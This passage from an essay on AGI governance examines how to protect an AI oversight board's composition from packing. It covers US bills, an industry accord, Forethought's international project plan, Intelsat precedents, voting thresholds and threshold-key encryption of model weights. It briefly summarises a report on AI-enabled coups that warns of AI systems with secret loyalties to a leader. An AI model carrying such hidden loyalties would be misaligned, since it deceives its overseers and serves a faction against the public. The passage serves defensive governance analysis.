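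Ordinary majority rule is not necessarily neutral, however. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether formal entrenchment deserves more suspicion than other ways of holding on to power, such as drawing favorable electoral districts or restricting the vote. If a board's rules aren't locked, control of the board may simply go to whoever is best at these other tactics.

The damage a lock does depends partly on how long it lasts. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, describes entrenchment as a scale from provisional to permanent. A provisional lock can expire unless a broad majority renews it, so a captured or failing body would not keep its protection indefinitely. But everyone would also know in advance when the body would become vulnerable.

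A party can also use a lock to secure what it gained by packing. Soon after the Privy Council's ruling, Queensland's Labor government copied Bavin's device. Its bill required a referendum before anyone could restore the upper house that 14 appointees had helped abolish.

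## Protecting the composition of an AGI oversight board

Nobody yet sits on an AGI oversight board, so its designers could lock its composition rules without favoring any sitting members. They would have little existing law to build on. As of early December 2026, Congress has not created a public board with authority over frontier AI (the industry's term for its most capable systems). The main bills before Congress would give that authority to individual officials.

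### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies training the largest models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. A new under secretary of commerce would license those organizations, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

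A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The bill is unlikely to pass and was still in committee in November.

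Under both bills, officials whom the president can dismiss would probably make the final decision, so there would be no composition rule to protect. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. The commission could help design a board, but it would propose solutions rather than approve or stop any model.

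What companies have accepted so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment,
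- an internal team that checks those controls,
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently,
- and an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not a law and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The clause on the committee sets no size, terms or method of selection. Directors normally choose a committee's members, so they could replace a member who objected to a release. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably hire another auditor.

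The government can also pressure company boards. On November 17, Nvidia's directors said they did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that the directors reversed course within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed them to reinstate him.

### Governing an international project

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an unusually concrete plan for a governing body, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the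 details to be wrong.

Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on a board of governors, with votes in proportion to its share. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). In its introduction to the series, Forethought argues that a project can get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions.

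The plan includes a draft treaty in plain English, which counts amendments to the treaty as major decisions, so changing the voting rules would itself require a major-decision vote. But the draft requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' consent. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but get no votes. If they bought the full 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States' 52% of all shares would give it 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77). Under the draft's wording, it could then amend the treaty alone, even though nobody had added a seat or changed a rule.

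The model for the plan is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's founders handled the same problem in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members would dilute everyone's share, so the agreement limited them to 17% of the votes in total and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. Intelsat operated under these rules for years and made most decisions unanimously.

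COMSAT, the private American company that managed Intelsat, also had a divided board. Telecommunications carriers had six of the fifteen seats, the general public had six, and the president appointed the other three directors.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* bases its model on a private corporation instead. It suggests strengthening the corporation's charter, for example by giving the board more resources for internal oversight. The corporation's home country could still pass laws to restrict it, which is useful if the company is reckless but means that the charter can't protect the board from that country's government.

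"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why control of such a project matters. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of that work instead. The report warns of AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. A government that packed an AGI oversight board could give itself that access. Hungary's voters removed Orbán's government sixteen years after it began changing the Constitutional Court, but a government with exclusive control of AGI might never face a free election.

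### A board of seven

Suppose a country creates an AGI oversight board with seven members who each serve a single seven-year term. One term ends every year. Nobody may train or deploy a system above a certain size unless five members vote for it. The seats belong to different institutions:

| Year the term ends | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|
| 1 | Government |
| 2 | National academy of sciences |
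| 3 | Opposition |
| 4 | Top court |
| 5 | Government |
| 6 | Allied countries, jointly |
| 7 | Opposition |

This board is an illustration, and no country has one like it. Authorization takes five votes of seven, so any three members can block it. Neither the government's two members nor the opposition's two can authorize or block anything alone.

A government that made every appointment and started with no supporters on the board would have five in its fifth year. With these appointing institutions, ordinary vacancies never give it more than two.

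Suppose the government wants to authorize a dangerous training run. Its own two members will vote for the run and the other five will not, so the government looks for a way to change the board. The result depends partly on whether the law sets a fixed threshold of five votes, whatever the board's size, or a proportional one of five sevenths of the sitting members, rounded up.

| Change | Sitting members | Government's votes | Fixed threshold | Proportional threshold |
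|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | Needs 5, fails | Needs 5, fails |
| Four new seats for its supporters | 11 | 6 | Needs 5, passes | Needs 8, fails |
| Abolition, then a new board of its supporters | 7 | 7 | Needs 5, passes | Needs 5, passes |
| Age limit removes three opponents, government replaces them | 7 | 5 | Needs 5, passes | Needs 5, passes |
| Age limit removes three opponents, original institutions replace them | 7 | 2 | Needs 5, fails | Needs 5, fails |
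| Government takes over the three neutral seats as terms end | 7 | 5 | Needs 5, passes | Needs 5, passes |
| Another agency takes over authorization | 7 | 2 | No vote needed | No vote needed |
| Three opponents' seats stay empty | 4 | 2 | Needs 5, nobody can pass anything | Needs 3, fails by one |

A proportional threshold protects against enlargement much better than a fixed one. If the government holds two of seven seats and needs five votes, it has to add only three seats under a fixed threshold. If the threshold is five-sevenths of the board, the government needs (5 − 2)/(2/7) = 10.5, so eleven new seats, which would give it 13 votes of 18.

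But a proportional threshold makes the board easier to paralyze. If the government adds one supporter, authorization requires six of eight votes, so the government's three members can block any project. Under a fixed threshold, the five original opponents can still authorize a project together, however many seats the government adds. A government might want such a veto to stop a company it dislikes while favoring another. Since neither type of threshold prevents both dangers, the law must also fix the number of seats.

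Abolishing the board makes the threshold irrelevant. Only a transitional rule that moves sitting members to any successor with the same functions would help, and only if the government could not repeal that rule alone. A new age limit is dangerous mainly if the government also controls the replacements. The law could let the institutions that made the original appointments fill the seats. It could also apply any new limit only to future members, as Britain did for its judges in 1959.

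Taking over the selection of the neutral members is slower. The academy's, the court's and the allies' seats fall vacant in the second, fourth and sixth years of each cycle, so the government couldn't fill all three before its fifth year in office. A government with a four-year term would have to win another election first. If the three seats fell vacant in consecutive years, it could fill them all by its third year. Spacing them out doesn't slow the government down if it also takes over the opposition's seats, because it could then fill the vacancies in years two, three and four of the cycle.

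Moving the board's functions may be the hardest change to notice. Proposals often define the systems they cover by the number of operations used in training. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause in the Sanders bill applies above 10^25 operations. Forethought's draft treaty requires permission above 10^27, a hundred times as many. If a government raised a board's limit from the first number to the second, the board would lose authority over every training run in between, even though its members stayed the same. Forethought would let the project itself adjust the limit. On the board of seven, changing the limit should take the same five votes as an authorization, and the law should forbid any other agency from authorizing the same work.

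Empty seats affect the two thresholds in opposite ways. If three of the seven seats are empty, a threshold of five sevenths of sitting members falls to three votes, and the government needs to persuade one opponent instead of three. The law can prevent this by requiring votes from five sevenths of all seats, filled or empty. The board could then do nothing with fewer than five members, so the law also needs a deadline for filling each seat, after which another institution makes the appointment.

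### The same rule in statute, charter and treaty

A government that can change a statute may not be able to change a company's charter or a treaty, so the country could put the board's size and selection rules in all three. The statute would require five votes for every authorization, the developer's charter would forbid its directors to proceed without those votes, and the treaty would oblige the country to keep the board's size and selection rules unchanged.

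If the charter and the treaty refer only to "the board established by statute", the legislature can change the board's composition under all three documents by amending the statute. To prevent this, each document would have to specify the number of seats and the appointing institutions itself, and provide that votes from any other board don't count.

Nobody appears to have protected one composition rule in all three ways. Intelsat is a partial precedent, since a US statute governed COMSAT's board and an international agreement fixed the countries' votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an outside body power over the company's board, but a legislature can override a company's charter.

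Three copies are also harder to correct if the original design was poor, because a legislature, a company and several foreign governments would all have to agree on the same change.

### Lawsuits and authorizations that lapse

Members who lose their seats need a court that can act before the new board does, and Delaware's courts sometimes act that quickly in disputes over company boards. A law on the AGI oversight board could name one court, require it to rule within 30 days and suspend the change until then. The law should also let members sue when the government adds seats, because this dilutes their votes and European law protects their terms of office better than their voting power. The institutions that appoint members should be able to sue too, in case the members are afraid to.

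The Supreme Court's record on fired US commissioners suggests that a promise of reinstatement may give board members little protection. A court might find it easier to cancel the new board's decisions than to order the president to accept a member he has dismissed. The developer would also know that its authorization might be void.

Under a lapse rule, each authorization would expire automatically after perhaps 90 days unless a board with the original size and selection rules renewed it. If the government packed the board, the existing authorizations would run out and the packed board could not lawfully issue new ones.

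Lapse rules for AI authorizations are only a proposal, but companies use similar clauses, such as the exit rights of UIP's partners in *Coster*. These clauses work because the partners are free to leave. An AGI project would also need partners who could leave, because otherwise the host government could ignore the lapse and keep the computers running. Forethought's plan includes several countries essential to the chip supply chain, among them the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A treaty could release them from any promise to supply the project if the host country changed the board irregularly.

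### Threshold keys

A technical lock can limit what a government gains by disobeying the law. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The project could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among the board's seven members so that any five could rebuild it but fewer could not. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme.

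The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Take a simple case, in which any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. Let the secret be 5 and choose a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

y = 5 + 3x.

The three people receive the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3, which is 8, 11 and 14. Suppose the people holding 8 and 14 meet. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3, and its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. One person alone learns nothing, because lines of every slope pass through a single point and each gives a different secret. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every possible secret equally likely.)

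For a five-of-seven scheme, the line becomes a curve with four random coefficients:

y = s + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴.

Each member holds one point on the curve. Five points are enough to find s, while four fit every possible value of s equally well. The method has been in practical use for years. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, uses a five-of-seven arrangement to protect the backup of its most important key.

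Threshold keys are useful against packing because a statute can't create new shares. If the government enlarges the board to eleven, it has six votes but still only two shares of the key. Dismissing a member doesn't give the government her share either.

The power to reissue the shares therefore becomes as important as the power to appoint members. Any five holders have this power, since together they can rebuild the key, encrypt the weights again and give new shares to whomever they like. Methods for replacing shares without rebuilding the key also need five holders. Someone who kept a copy of the key when the project created it could reissue the shares alone. The safest arrangement would have the members' own devices create the shares jointly, so that no one ever saw the whole key.

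Because of ordinary turnover, the board would also have to issue new shares each year and destroy the old ones. If departing members copied their shares to their successors instead, five former members could together rebuild the key after five years. The board also has to avoid losing current shares, because if three of the seven disappeared, nobody could open the weights again. A backup solves that problem but gives power to whoever keeps it.

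Forethought wants the founding countries to hold parts of the encrypted weights, if this is technically feasible, and to unlock them only when two thirds agree. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others, and any four countries could block the unlocking. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centers. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project after it has built AGI, but they are still proposals. Half of the data centers would also be in the United States, where the government could send troops and engineers to disable the switches.

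The key also gives little protection once a model is running, because ordinary computers must decrypt the weights to use them. A government that seized a data center then might copy the decrypted weights, and a government with enough chips could train another model. Threshold keys can delay a takeover and force the people behind it to act openly, but they can't replace control over the computers.

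### Objections

Congress could repeal the statute that sets the board's composition rules, and no clause in the statute would reliably prevent that. But a repeal would have to survive the filibuster and the president's veto. With Congress and the presidency in different hands from January 2027, neither party could write the composition rules alone. This makes it a good time to agree on fair rules, though Trump's hostility to AI regulation makes agreement unlikely. Shares of a key held in other countries would also survive a repeal, because Congress could order American members to surrender their shares but could not order the Dutch government to do so.

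A US board would face a more serious problem. Presidents claim control over executive bodies, and since the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, they could probably fire the board's members at will. The Constitution also restricts who may appoint federal officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down the makeup of an election commission because congressional leaders had chosen some of its members. In the United States, the president would therefore have to nominate all seven members of the board, perhaps from lists that the other institutions supplied, and courts might not let Congress make those lists binding.

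The fixed voting threshold would still help. If a president fired the five members who opposed him, the remaining two would be three short of the five votes required. He could stop the board from working but could not get its approval until the Senate confirmed replacements, provided the law also ruled out acting members. This protection is worth having, although it fails if his party controls the Senate. A treaty body offers more protection because the president can't dismiss other countries' representatives, but it would give American voters less control over decisions that affect them.

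Emergencies are another reason to doubt that a government would respect the board. The government might learn that a rival country was close to AGI, or need a new model to stop a cyberattack, and getting five votes could take too long. If the law has no emergency procedure, the government will probably invent one, and then it alone will decide when the emergency is over.

A good law would make stopping easier than starting. Three members could halt a training run for two weeks, since three can already refuse to authorize one. Starting is riskier, so an emergency vote of four might allow only ten days' use of a system the board had already tested, with no extension unless five members agreed. Intelsat had a milder rule of this kind. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the share of votes the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5% to 8.5% if the members had not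 agreed after 60 days. The United States still needed an ally's support, but a few countries could not block a decision indefinitely.

Lapse rules can also serve people who want to sabotage the project. An opposition party could cancel every authorization by refusing to fill its seats, or a hostile legislature could do so by making a small irregular change. A foreign rival would have reason to encourage them. The drafters could reduce this risk by specifying that vacancies never cause a lapse, that only a court can declare one, and that systems already in safe use may continue for a time. Each of these exceptions also helps a government that really has packed the board. For example, if the authorizations continue for 60 days after a court's ruling, the government can keep using the system during that time. It seems a reasonable compromise to allow a short period for new training and a longer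 one for systems that hospitals and businesses depend on.

The last objection, that the board may be wrong, is the hardest to answer. A member appointed in 2027 would still be voting in 2034, and few people can say what AI will look like by then. Because authorization requires five of seven votes, it is easier to refuse than to authorize, so the board could block a system that would have saved many lives, or drive the work to a country with no board. Locking the board's composition would also protect members who had become too close to the company they oversee, or a flawed design like the US Atomic Energy Commission's.

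Part of the answer is to lock only who sits on the board and how many votes a decision needs, and leave safety standards to ordinary decisions. The lock could also have an end date. Intelsat's founders called their 1964 agreement interim and promised to renegotiate it. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no longer allowed the US more than 40% of the votes. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement, with a permanent agreement required within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

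Holding the first review five years after AGI carries a risk that Intelsat didn't face. In the early 1970s the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations and use the satellites, so it had reason to accept a smaller share. Five years after AGI, the country with the most control over the project might no longer need anyone's cooperation. It would be safer to hold the first review before the project has built AGI, while leaving is still a realistic option for every member.
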